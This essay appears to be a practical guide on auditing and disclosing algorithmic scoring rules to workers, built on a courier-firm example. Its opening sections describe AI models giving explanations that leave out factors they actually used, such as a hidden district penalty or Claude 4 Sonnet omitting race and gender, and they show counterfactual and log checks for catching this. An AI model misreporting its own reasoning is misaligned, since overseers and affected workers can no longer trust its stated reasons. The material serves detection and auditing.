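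Even 50 flips out of 50 would not prove that punctuality caused the refusals. Suppose the model behaves like the old formula but takes three points off anyone who lives in the North district. A courier there with an on-time rate of 84, an acceptance rate of 70 and a customer rating of 90 should score 42 + 21 + 18 = 81 and choose first. The deduction lowers the score to 78. The message correctly says that an on-time rate of 88 would have been enough, because the extra four points would raise the score by two, to 80. The message therefore passes the test, even though the courier would have chosen first without the deduction.

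#### Change a factor that the message does not name

To find the deduction, the firm has to change the district and leave the rates alone. It should include couriers who got first choice as well as those who did not, since the change could affect either. Suppose it runs 400 records twice, once with a North address and once with a South address:

effect = (a − b) / N

Here a is the number of couriers who get first choice only with the South address, b is the number who get it only with the North address, and N is the number of records. If a is 19, b is 5 and N is 400, the effect is 14/400, or 3.5 percentage points in favour of the South. If the address made no difference, a and b should be about equal, and a split as uneven as 19 to 5 would occur less than 1% of the time. The firm should then read the reasons in those 24 pairs to see whether any cite the district.

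The first check's 50 records would be too few for this. An effect of 3.5 percentage points would change fewer than two of those decisions on net, which the firm could easily mistake for chance. If the firm tests many factors, it also needs a stricter standard of proof, because some will appear to matter by chance.

The same method works for sex, but the firm must change every sign of it, including first names and pronouns. Other details can also stand in for a factor. Karvonen and Marks found racial differences when they removed names and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black or a mostly white university. The firm would also need to interpret the result. If journeys from the North take longer, it might have a defensible reason to consider the district, but it should state that reason and let couriers challenge it.

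#### Ask twice and compare

The firm can also run the same record through the model several times and compare the decisions and reasons. If the decision changes, the firm should not present the result in its message as a settled judgement of the courier's work. If only the reason changes, both reasons may be true, since a courier two points short could reach 80 by improving either punctuality or acceptance. The firm should test each reason before deciding that the model invented it.

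Bad explanations can have causes other than inconsistency. Mayne and colleagues reworded one model's decision task 50 times to test whether its suggested changes had failed only because its decisions were unstable. Of the suggestions that failed at first, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings. Agreement between answers is also weak evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones, because a model can leave out the same factor every time, as Claude 4 Sonnet did with race and gender.

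#### Compare the reasons with the logged inputs

A firm can catch invented reasons by checking messages against a log of exactly what the model received. If a message blames a customer complaint and the log contains no complaint, the firm should withdraw the message. If the message gives an acceptance rate of 70 and the log has 74, either the model or the program that filled in the message made a mistake.

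The firm can also use the log to decide what to test next. If the model received home addresses and no message mentions them, the district is an obvious factor to test. The firm should also search the stored traces for the district, although a mention doesn't settle whether it mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, often mentioned applicants' demographics and sometimes called them irrelevant. Only changing the demographics can show whether they were. If the firm doesn't need the addresses, it can stop giving them to the model.

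### Use a rule that explains itself

The courier firm could avoid most of this work by keeping its formula, because the formula itself is the explanation. A courier can read it and see that it deducts nothing for living in the North.

Publishing a rule works only if the firm uses it. A firm could instead make decisions with a hidden model and publish a simple formula that matches the model most of the time. An auditor can check by applying the formula to every logged decision. If three results in 100 differ from the log, the firm must explain them, perhaps as a supervisor's corrections. A rule the firm follows can still be unfair, but couriers can see what to object to.

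Simple rules can come close to complex models in accuracy, despite the usual objection that they are less accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older research in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, evaluated more flexible models that add up a separate curve for each input. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider those results strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A simple model that does well on average can still do much worse on a few tasks. Billa and colleagues also compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was reliably best at sorting cases into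 two groups, so a firm should try several on its own records.

The objection hardly applies to the choice of shifts. The score reflects how much the firm values punctuality, acceptance and ratings. It doesn't predict anything that could turn out right or wrong, so a complex model would only make those priorities harder to see.

Accuracy matters more if the firm wants to detect fraudulent deliveries. Suppose a complex model classifies 90% of 1,000 suspicious deliveries correctly and a simple rule 88%, so the model makes 100 mistakes and the rule 120. If couriers can see the rule and get 20 more mistakes corrected than they could with the model, the firm ends up with the same number of errors. But couriers would have no reason to report frauds that the rule missed, so the comparison depends on how many of the 120 mistakes are false accusations. The firm should count both false accusations and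 missed frauds before it gives up a rule that couriers can check.

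## Estimate whether workers could game a disclosed rule

A courier who can read the firm's scoring formula can look for easy ways to raise the score. If the easiest way is to do better work, the firm gains by publishing the formula. If the easiest way is a trick, the firm can often make the trick harder instead of hiding the formula. Economists and computer scientists have found conditions under which hiding part of a rule works better, but they are narrow, and several no longer hold once workers share what they have learned.

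### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means raising a measured score without doing better work. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define it as socially undesirable behaviour that gives people better results than they deserve. This definition excludes using knowledge of a rule to become better qualified or to avoid an undeserved bad result, though an employer might complain about either. For example, a courier might turn down orders from a restaurant that is always slow, because the firm counts the restaurant's delays against the courier. The firm may dislike this, but it isn't gaming under this definition if the late deliveries would have given the courier an undeservedly low score.

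The same disclosure can produce both gaming and improvement. Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, an earlier working paper, gives the example of a law school that announces a minimum score on the admission test. Applicants will work to raise their scores, which is a problem if the work doesn't also make them better law students. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, similarly distinguishes causal features, which make a person better qualified when they change, from proxy features, which don't. Studying more changes a causal feature, while opening another credit card to raise a credit score changes only a proxy.

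*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes three forms of gaming, all of which a courier could try. The courier could move effort from work the firm doesn't measure to work it does, for example by riding so fast that the food spills. They could exploit the way the firm classifies events, such as by accepting an order and then cancelling it. They could also shift work in time, perhaps by saving difficult jobs for a week when the score doesn't matter.

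### When a trick pays

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of decision rules whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. Podimata traces the standard model to work by Hardt and colleagues in 2016. The firm announces a rule, and each person then picks the record that leaves them best off:

gain = value(x′) − cost(x, x′)

Here x is the person's present record, x′ is the changed record, value(x′) is what the new result is worth to them, and cost(x, x′) is the cost of making the change. People change their record only if the value of passing exceeds that cost.

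Suppose early choice of shifts is worth €12 a week to the courier who scored 78. Raising the on-time rate from 78 to 82 by working better costs €10 in time and effort. But the firm counts an order as accepted even if the courier cancels it a minute later. Accepting and then cancelling seven more orders costs only €5.

| What the courier does | Value | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | €0 | €0 |
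| Delivers more orders on time | €12 | €10 | €2 |
| Accepts seven more orders and cancels them | €12 | €5 | €7 |

If the firm publishes this rule, the courier will accept orders and then cancel them to raise the acceptance rate. This avoids the risk that seven extra deliveries would arrive late and lower the on-time rate. Customers wait longer while the firm finds another courier, and the acceptance rate becomes a worse measure of who is willing to work.

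If the firm instead counts cancellations as refusals, the courier could still fake seven acceptances by persuading customers to cancel, but doing so would cost €20. The trick would now lose the courier €8, while punctuality would still gain €2. The courier therefore becomes more punctual, even though the firm has disclosed just as much as before.

The firm can make the same comparison for couriers with other scores by working out what each extra point costs. Earning a point through real punctuality costs €5, while faking one costs about €2.40 under the old way of counting and about €9.50 under the new one.

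Raising the cutoff is the standard response in this literature, but it is worse for honest couriers. At the old price, a courier could fake up to 16 acceptances for no more than €12 and add 4.8 points to their score. To keep out all couriers whose true score is below 80, the firm would have to raise the cutoff to almost 85. A courier who honestly scores 83 would then have to improve or cheat to reach it.

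Secrecy may not stop the trick either. A courier who is unsure whether acceptances count will still fake them if the chance that they do is above 5/12, or about 42%. Working harder on punctuality is worthwhile only if the courier is at least 83% sure that it will earn early choice. The same doubt can therefore discourage honest effort without stopping the faking. In practice, couriers would probably be surer about punctuality, since most people would guess that a delivery firm measures it.

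### The case for hiding the weights

The best argument for secrecy is that workers who know the rule may neglect part of the job. Ederer and colleagues trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which parts the examiners would test. They also describe law schools that, knowing the weights used in a published ranking, admitted fewer full-time students to raise the median test score that counts towards their place.

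Suppose a courier has ten hours to divide between delivering faster and handling orders with more care. An hour earns €2 on one task and €1 on the other. If the courier knows which is which, all ten hours go to the better-paid task and earn €20. If the firm decides by a coin toss after the work is done, the courier faces these possibilities:

| How the courier spends the hours | Speed pays double | Care pays double | Average |
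|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on speed | €20 | €10 | €15 |
| Five on each | €15 | €15 | €15 |

The two choices pay the same on average, so a courier who doesn't mind risk has no reason to prefer either. A risk-averse courier does some of both to get the certain €15.

This example overstates the need for secrecy. The firm could publish equal rates of €1.50 an hour for both tasks, and the courier would earn €15 however they split their hours, with no reason to neglect either task. The argument by Ederer and colleagues also assumes that each worker finds one of the tasks easier and that the firm doesn't know which. With equal published rates, a courier who is even slightly better at speed will spend all ten hours on it. Ederer and colleagues prove that no published linear scheme (one that pays a fixed rate for each result) can get both kinds of worker to do some of both tasks. Letting workers choose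 from a menu of such schemes doesn't solve the problem.

Their solution is to choose at random between two published sets of weights. Workers know both sets and the odds, but not which set will apply to them. This is much less secretive than hiding what the firm measures.

The lottery works only if workers dislike risk enough to spend time on the task they find harder. Suppose the courier's satisfaction grows with the square root of earnings, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion. If care takes 5% more time than speed for the same result, the courier spends about seven hours on speed and three on care. If it takes 20% more time, the courier accepts the gamble and spends all ten hours on speed.

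Ederer and colleagues find that the lottery is more likely to beat the best published linear scheme under these conditions:

- Workers have only a weak preference between the tasks.
- Workers are strongly risk-averse.
- The firm has much to gain from balanced work.
- The errors in measuring the two tasks are small or closely correlated.

Publishing the weights is better if the firm knows which task each worker finds easier, or if workers don't mind risk enough for the lottery to change what they do. It is also better if the firm gains less from balanced effort than workers lose by providing it.

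The lottery makes pay uncertain even when it works. The courier who spends seven hours on speed and three on care earns about €17 or €12.60, depending on the toss. In the model, the firm has to raise average pay to compensate workers for this uncertainty. A platform whose couriers have few other options might not compensate them.

Ederer and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated published scheme could do better than the lottery. They set such schemes aside as hard to describe and understand, but some are simple. The firm could base pay on the lower of a courier's speed and care results, and every courier would see that neglecting either one reduces their pay. One unlucky week on either measure would also lower a courier's pay, but the courier would know the rule. Neither this scheme nor the lottery does much about cancelled orders, which stay easy to fake whichever weights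 apply.

### When disclosure makes people work harder

Publishing a rule can help a firm even if it makes one of the rule's inputs useless. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) show this with a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*. The firm can't directly tell which applicants are able, so it looks at education, which makes anyone more productive, and at a trait that has nothing to do with the work but is more common among able applicants (in their example, wearing glasses).

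Suppose 100 people apply and half are able. An able employee produces €160 of work and the others produce nothing. Training adds €40 to anyone's output, and the job pays €100. Of the able applicants, 80% have the trait, compared with 20% of the others. If nobody trains, the firm hires the 50 people with the trait, of whom 40 are able. It gains €60 on each of those 40 and loses €100 on each of the other ten, for a surplus of €1,400.

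Once the firm publishes the rule, everybody acquires the trait, so the firm can no longer use it to tell people apart. The outcome then depends on how much training costs each group.

| Who trains | Surplus if the firm hides the trait | Surplus if it publishes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at first; able applicants after disclosure | €1,400 | €5,000 |
| Nobody at first; everyone after disclosure | €1,400 | €2,000 |
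| Nobody in either case | €1,400 | €0 |
| Everyone in both cases | €3,400 | €2,000 |

In the first row, able applicants can no longer rely on the trait, so they train to stand out, and the firm hires exactly the people it wants. In the second, the firm can't distinguish the groups at all, but the training makes its employees productive enough to compensate. In the last two rows, disclosure doesn't change who trains, so the firm only loses a useful clue.

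Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers transparency, applicants prefer secrecy, although both sides can gain when training is cheap enough for everyone. In the first row, an able applicant without training had an 80% chance of a €100 job before disclosure, which is worth €80. After disclosure the job is certain, but an applicant who pays more than €20 for training is worse off. The less able applicants lose the 20% chance they had. An employer that calls disclosure a benefit to workers should check how much extra work it will cause them.

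The result depends on the assumption that nobody can fake the training. It supports the courier firm publishing the weight on real punctuality, but it doesn't support publishing an acceptance rate that couriers can raise by cancelling orders.

### When people guess the rule wrongly

Workers who don't know a rule usually try to work it out. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that expects people to adapt to its rule and makes the rule stricter to allow for this, but keeps it secret. They define the price of opacity as the extra mistakes the firm makes as a result:

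price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the real rule

Suppose the firm judges 1,000 people and makes 50 mistakes if it publishes the rule. If it hides the rule, 150 people who would have passed guess the rule wrongly and fail. At most 50 of them would have passed by mistake, so secrecy corrects at most 50 mistakes and creates at least 100 new ones. More generally, Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule leads to more mistakes than publishing it whenever the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the error rate under disclosure.

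They then simulated applicants using 20,222 real loan requests from the lending website Prosper. When each applicant could learn from only a few earlier decisions, secrecy reduced the firm's accuracy by about nine percentage points. With 4,096 earlier decisions, secrecy still reduced it by about four points. When applicants had little information, the firm wrongly refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under full disclosure. People with few contacts have fewer decisions to learn from, so secrecy at the courier firm could be hardest on a new courier who knows nobody at the depot.

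These figures don't show that secrecy always reduces accuracy. The simulated firm made its rule stricter because it expected applicants to know the rule, but then kept it secret from them. When no applicants changed their records, an ordinary rule was about as accurate as the stricter rule was with fully informed applicants. A firm that could keep its rule completely secret would therefore have lost little accuracy by using the ordinary one. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy made the rule more accurate.

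*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a firm that keeps updating its rule. People can't see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of the old ones, as applicants do when a university publishes last year's cutoff. Hiding the current rule can multiply the firm's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember old rules. If γ is 0.8, the factor is five. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different records that people could alter to look the same.

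This is a worst-case result, and the proof assumes that the firm doesn't choose its rules at random and that some rule would classify everyone correctly. A courier firm that changed its weights every month should expect some couriers to keep working toward the previous month's targets, but it shouldn't expect five times as many mistakes.

### Telling workers part of the rule

A firm can also publish a range of possible rules. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of an employer that says a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who want to be sure of passing have to prepare for both. The model assumes that the real rule is always within the range and that people change their record only if the change works under every rule in the range.

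In this model, the most accurate policy is usually partial disclosure. But widening the range never reduces the effort qualified people need to be sure of passing, and often increases it.

The range also has to discourage gaming rather than real improvement. Suppose the courier firm says that punctuality has a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, customer ratings have a fixed weight of 0.2, and acceptance makes up the rest. To be sure of reaching 80 through punctuality alone, the courier now needs an on-time rate of 85 instead of 82. At €2.50 for each point of on-time rate, that costs €17.50, which is more than early choice is worth. But seven more acceptances are still enough under every possible weighting. If cancelled orders count as accepted, the range discourages the courier from improving punctuality, but the courier can still reach 80 for €5 by accepting orders and cancelling them.

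In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) instead let the firm publish several rules and the odds of using each, then draw one at random for each decision. The best mix of rules can't be less accurate than the best single rule, because the firm could always set the odds of using that rule to 100%. In tests on three datasets, choosing between two rules with equal odds did better than the best single rule when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard, and adding more rules helped little.

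Geary and Gouk also compare the lottery with hiding one fixed rule. Hiding can work better while people act alone, but it loses its advantage once they pool a few observations. The lottery keeps its advantage because past draws don't help anyone predict the next one. Its drawback is fairness, since two couriers with identical records could get different shifts, and the firm would have to tell the unlucky one that the difference had nothing to do with their work.

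### Which assumptions fit the couriers

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about what workers know and what they can change.

| Work | What people know without full disclosure | How they can respond | Which policy does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ederer and colleagues | The possible weights, but not which will apply | Move effort between two useful tasks | A lottery, if workers are risk-averse enough |
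| Wang and colleagues | Education counts; the other trait is secret | Train, or copy a useless trait | Disclosure, if it leads to enough training |
| Ghalme and colleagues | A sample of past decisions | Change their record, not their real quality | Often disclosure |
| Shao and colleagues | Past rules | Change their record, not their real quality | Disclosure, in the worst case |
| Hikri and Rosenfeld | A truthful range of rules | Change their record, not their real quality | Usually partial disclosure |

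The weights are unlikely to stay secret, because couriers can compare scores at the depot and a single explanation can reveal them. Hiding fixed weights would mostly disadvantage couriers who are new or isolated. The lottery by Ederer and colleagues doesn't depend on keeping the possible weights secret, but it is designed for a firm whose couriers neglect one useful task, not for one whose couriers cancel orders.

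Two rules can also produce different results even when a firm discloses them equally fully. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated 500 ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan, who each followed advice from a language model aimed at maximising the driver's income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to other areas. When the researchers gave the models a description of the rules as detailed as the EU's Platform Work Directive requires, the share of offers drivers declined fell from about 80% to 25%.

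The platform's profit fell by 3.7% if it sent drivers to places where it had just lost customers, but didn't change if it used a forecast of demand. When only some drivers used a language model, they mostly took fares from the other drivers under the first rule, but served extra passengers under the forecast. The simulated drivers had no memory, so they couldn't learn to cooperate against the platform, as some real drivers have done by logging off together to raise prices. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the choice of rule matters than that disclosure is safe.

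### A checklist for harmful gaming

Employers often object that workers will game a disclosed rule, but don't explain how. In their working paper, Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if several conditions hold at once. The measure must be loose enough to leave room for gaming. Workers must be able to change what is measured, and the change must be worthwhile for them. The change must also raise their score without making them more deserving. Cofone and Strandburg add that disclosing an obviously relevant factor tells people little new unless the firm explains in detail how it counts.

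The courier firm can apply these conditions to each input, starting with the original rule that counts a cancelled order as accepted.

| Condition | On-time rate | Acceptance rate | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the measure leave room for gaming? | A little, if couriers can mark orders as delivered early | Yes, through cancelled orders | Some, if friends can leave ratings |
| Can the courier change it? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
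| Is the change worth €12? | Yes, at €10 | Yes, at €5 | No, since the courier would need a perfect 100 |
| Can it rise without better work? | Not if the firm checks arrival times | Yes | Yes, with false ratings |
| Would disclosure tell couriers much? | Only the exact weight | Yes, that cancelled orders count | Only the exact weight |

Only the acceptance rate meets every condition. If the firm counts cancellations as refusals, faking costs €20 and the third condition fails. In that case, the risk of gaming gives the firm little reason to hide the weight of 0.3. The firm should repeat the exercise for couriers with other scores, since someone at 79.5 would need far fewer false ratings than this courier.

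The checklist rests on a legal and economic argument and hasn't been tested as a way to predict how many workers will cheat. It is also better at identifying tricks than neglected tasks. A courier who really delivers more orders on time appears to pass the fourth test, even if the extra speed leads to spilled food and dangerous riding. The firm should therefore ask whether the change improves the whole job, including the parts the firm doesn't measure.

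Even when every condition holds, Cofone and Strandburg don't conclude that the firm may keep the rule secret. Disclosure also lets workers correct errors and lets outsiders detect bias, and these benefits may outweigh the harm from gaming. In their 2026 article, they warn that employers can use the threat of gaming to hide a badly designed rule. An employer that objects to disclosure because of gaming should be able to name the trick, estimate what a worker would have to spend or give up to use it, and explain why it can't change the rule to stop it.

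## Decide what to withhold and whom to tell instead

The courier firm should publish its scoring rule, change how it counts cancelled orders, and keep secret only a few details that would help people cheat, such as which deliveries it plans to check. It can show those details to the couriers' representatives or an independent auditor. The evidence from real workplaces is limited, but it favours publishing the rule over hiding it. When one freelance platform made its ratings secret, workers could no longer tell how to do well, and some took their work elsewhere.

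### A platform that hid its rating rule

For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied that platform for over three years through interviews, documents and observation as a registered user. The platform originally based ratings on clients' scores for each project and gave more weight to expensive projects (Gaskell, *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*). In a post for the blog Marxist Sociology, Rahman writes that workers easily gamed this system and nearly all had close to five stars. Clients couldn't use such ratings to choose between freelancers, so the platform replaced the ratings with a score whose criteria it kept secret.

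Far fewer freelancers received top scores under the new system. This made them easier to rank, but it doesn't show that the ranking was more accurate, because random scores would also have spread people out.

Some workers saw their score fall after a project even though, as far as they knew, nothing had gone wrong. One of the highest-rated workers compared the score to a grade based on unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" Experienced freelancers were no better at working out the rule. When someone thought they had found a pattern, the algorithm changed or a colleague's experience contradicted it. Rahman's (2019) dissertation on the same change, *Invisible cages*, calls the result "superstitious reactivity" because workers could never verify whether their actions affected their success.

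Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others did less on the platform. Their choice depended partly on how much they relied on it for income and whether their score had fallen. Gaskell reports that highly rated freelancers who relied on the platform tended to experiment after their score fell, but otherwise limited their activity to protect it. Rahman's post describes dependent workers with falling scores who tried to move clients off the platform, at the risk of suspension. High and low performers reacted differently, which may explain why the two accounts don't quite match.

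The platform also lost revenue when clients and freelancers arranged work privately. Workers who didn't depend on the platform looked for jobs elsewhere.

This evidence comes from one platform, with no comparison group, and workers there had no way to appeal their scores or learn more about them. Some of the harm may have come from the lack of an appeal rather than from secrecy. Still, the case gives employers reason to doubt that secrecy will end gaming. Freelancers who had inflated their ratings under the old system had a reason to avoid the platform altogether under the new one.

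### How workers game measures they know about

Workers do game ratings they understand. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022) describes research by Rahman, who spent years as a worker and customer on a freelance platform, and Lindsey Cameron, who did the same on a ride-hailing platform. Some freelancers demanded five stars before they would start a job, or offered a discount for a high rating. Others asked a friendly client to split one project into several contracts so that the client could rate them several times. Drivers cancelled trips with riders they expected to rate them badly.

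Offering customers a discount for a high rating is gaming, but a driver who cancels on an abusive rider may only be avoiding an undeserved low rating. Hiding the weights would do little to prevent either, because workers would still know that customers' ratings matter.

The best measurements of gaming come from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the text of every query that about 5,000 employees of a large Chinese medical-device company sent to its AI assistant. Few people used the assistant at first, so the company required each employee to send 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly missed this target about 2% of average monthly pay. Within three months, the share of employees who had tried the assistant rose from 15% to 59%, but 31% of queries under the target were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work. Of the employees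 who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and activity surged in the last days before the deadline.

The courier firm could look for similar signs, such as many scores just above 80 or a rush of cancelled orders at the end of the week. A cluster at 80 wouldn't prove cheating, since an honest courier might also stop making extra effort after reaching the cutoff. Gong and colleagues could make a stronger case because they had the queries themselves. The firm would likewise need to look at the orders behind the scores.

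American technology companies had similar trouble in 2026 when they counted the tokens employees used with AI tools. *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, reports that Amazon employees ran useless tasks to climb a ranking of AI activity, which the company later shut down. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that new guidelines tell engineers usage is not the goal. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) cites behavioural psychologists who advise employers to decide which outcomes they want before collecting data.

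Keeping such a measure secret can hide a worse problem than gaming. Huxiu also reports that 26 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it considered their AI use when choosing whom to lay off and kept counting that use while people were on sick or parental leave. If that is true, employees who knew how the company measured AI use could have objected before the layoffs.

Surveys provide little evidence on whether openness increases this kind of behaviour overall. Becker (2025), in *How Transparency and Value Affect Platform Workers’ Workaround Use and Continuance Intention*, surveyed platform workers and concluded that transparency reduces workarounds. But Becker distinguishes benevolent workarounds from malevolent ones, so a lower total may not mean less cheating. A survey also can't rule out that more open platforms treat workers better and so give them less to work around. Zohrabi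 and Johnson (2025), in *When Transparency Backfires*, propose that transparency can sometimes increase resistance and plan to test this on 480 gig workers.

### What people do when they know an AI is judging them

Even telling workers that an AI assesses them can change how they behave. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) summarises twelve studies with over 13,000 participants. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), people who expected an AI to assess them tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they believed that AI values this most. An employer that discloses only that it uses AI may therefore leave workers to act on a stereotype of what the AI rewards.

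In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2025) recommend telling candidates exactly what the AI evaluates and regularly checking whether they have started to behave alike. The advice is sensible, but it concerns people presenting themselves to an employer. A courier has less opportunity to seem analytical, though one who assumes the software measures only speed might handle food less carefully.

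Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested the effect on a paid task. They asked 208 people to write captions for 20 images, telling some that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a human would. Everyone had the same criteria and could earn a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. ChatGPT and human graders later each scored all the captions.

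| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' grade (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The two kinds of grader disagreed about which group did better overall. But when Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, both kinds preferred those by people who expected a human judge, by a modest 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. Pasting text, which the researchers treated as a sign of outside help, did not explain the other group's lower quality.

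People who expected ChatGPT to judge them also reported that a high score from it would please them less, which could explain why they took less care even if they weren't trying to trick it. Publishing more about the criteria would not solve that problem, since everyone already knew them. A firm could instead have a person look at some of the work, as Almog and colleagues suggest where quality matters most.

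### Scores that change the behaviour they predict

A personal score can also affect the person who sees it. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, gave 566 people the role of borrower in a game with real money. An investor could keep ten units, worth ten cents each, or hand them over. If the investor handed them over, the borrower received 30 units and could return any number, including none.

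Some borrowers learned that a machine-learning model had used their answers to a questionnaire to predict whether they would return more than ten. The researchers also told them whether the investor had seen the prediction. Before learning their own prediction, borrowers had to say what they would return under each possible one, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses to both.

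| Prediction | Average return if the investor had not seen it | Average return if the investor had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Would return more than ten | 13.22 | 13.45 |
| Would return ten or less | 10.45 | 9.13 |

Borrowers who received no prediction returned 12.15 on average, so those who received one moved towards what the model predicted. Bauer and Gill suggest that the prediction gave borrowers an idea of what others expected of them. If an investor trusted them despite a low prediction, they could also tell themselves that the investor hadn't expected much back.

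The effect came mainly from incorrect predictions. Generous borrowers returned 13.73 without a prediction, but only 9.49 when the investor had seen a prediction that they would be selfish. Correct predictions made no significant difference. Bauer and Gill identified generous people from a survey answer that predicted behaviour correctly only 63% of the time, so they will have misclassified some borrowers.

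This is a reason for caution about predictions such as "likely to quit", but a much weaker one for hiding the courier's score of 78. That score describes past work, and the courier gains by raising it. Borrowers played once and kept whatever they did not return, so acting on a bad prediction earned them money. They also could not correct the prediction. If a firm hid its predictions to avoid influencing people, those it had misjudged could not find out. It would be better not to use such predictions to allocate shifts at all.

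### Options between full disclosure and secrecy

#### Publish the factors but not the weights

A firm can tell couriers that punctuality, acceptance and ratings count without giving the weights. This makes it harder for couriers to work out the easiest way to reach 80, and lets the firm adjust the weights without a public argument. This is much better than the freelance platform's secret score, because couriers at least know what to work on.

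But they may misjudge how much they need to improve. The courier with rates of 78, 70 and 90 might assume that all three count equally and that two more points on any of them would be enough. Raising the on-time rate from 78 to 80 would bring the score only to 79. The weights are also hard to keep secret, because a single explanation can reveal them, and EU law requires platforms to disclose the relative importance of the rates anyway.

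#### Publish after the period ends

A firm can publish last month's weights once it has allocated that month's shifts. Couriers can then check past results, but they can't tailor their work to the weights while those weights still apply. This only works if the weights keep changing, because otherwise last month's weights reveal this month's. Constant change would bring back some of the uncertainty that freelancers faced on Rahman's platform, and couriers would waste effort on targets that no longer applied. The EU's Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to tell workers about changes that affect their work before making them.

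Delay makes more sense for details that don't tell people how to do the job well. Kellogg Insight reports that some workers gave low ratings to customers they suspected of doing the same to them. A courier also knows where the customer lives. The firm could show couriers their average rating each week and release individual ratings once a month, in random order and without addresses.

This delay usually does little harm. If a courier has 39 ratings that average 90 and a customer then gives a zero, the average falls to 87.75 and the courier's score drops by 0.45 points. A courier with a score of 80.2 could lose their first choice of shifts as a result, so couriers near the cutoff should be able to ask the firm to check a suspicious rating immediately.

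#### Repair the measure

A firm can reduce gaming while keeping the rule public by changing how it counts. The Chinese medical-device company, for example, halved its target to 100 queries. Its branches introduced the lower target at different times, and some never did, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same months.

The lower target cut monthly queries by about 29 per employee, and 26 of those were repeated or off-task. The number of useful queries did not change significantly. Sales rose by 7% among the more than 500 sales staff whose results the company recorded, perhaps because they spent less time filling the quota. The sales figures come from only eight branches, so the size of that gain is less certain than the fall in useless queries.

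After the change, 11% of users still stopped at exactly 100, and 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task. The company could also have excluded exact repeats from the count, although employees might then have reworded them. Fixing a metric can take several attempts and may mean giving up a convenient number, but it protects honest workers as well as the firm, and it still works once everyone knows the rule.

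#### Check at random

Some tricks are hard to remove by changing the formula. For example, a courier could mark an order as delivered two streets away to improve the on-time rate. The firm could announce that it checks a random share of couriers each week without saying whom:

gain from faking = value − cost − q × (value + penalty)

Here q is the chance of a check, and the formula assumes that a check always detects faking and cancels the early choice it earned. Suppose early choice is worth €12, faking costs €5 and honest improvement leaves the courier €2 better off, as before. If couriers caught faking lose only their early choice, the firm must check more than about 42% of couriers each week to make faking less attractive than honest improvement. If they also face a penalty worth €24, the firm needs to check only about 14%.

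However, harsh penalties make mistakes more serious. If the firm checks 14 honest couriers a week and wrongly accuses one in 20, it will make about 36 false accusations a year. It should therefore let couriers respond before penalising them. Frequent checks may also reduce effort. Almog and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that this happens when monitoring exceeds a certain level. They also cite a field experiment in which call-centre workers responded to monitoring much as this calculation assumes, as "rational cheaters".

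#### Give the full rule to representatives or an auditor

A firm can show a sensitive detail to representatives who will check it on workers' behalf but won't use it to raise their own scores. This exposes the detail less than publishing it would, while still giving workers more protection than complete secrecy. Representatives can also see patterns across the fleet that no single courier could. On Rahman's platform, a representative could at least have established whether a falling score came from the rule or a mistake.

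The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. In the study by Hinns and colleagues, the simulated auditor missed the concealment when it checked only a few people, so representatives need access to many decisions and the means to rerun them, as well as a copy of the formula. They also need time and expert help, which EU law requires larger platforms to pay for.

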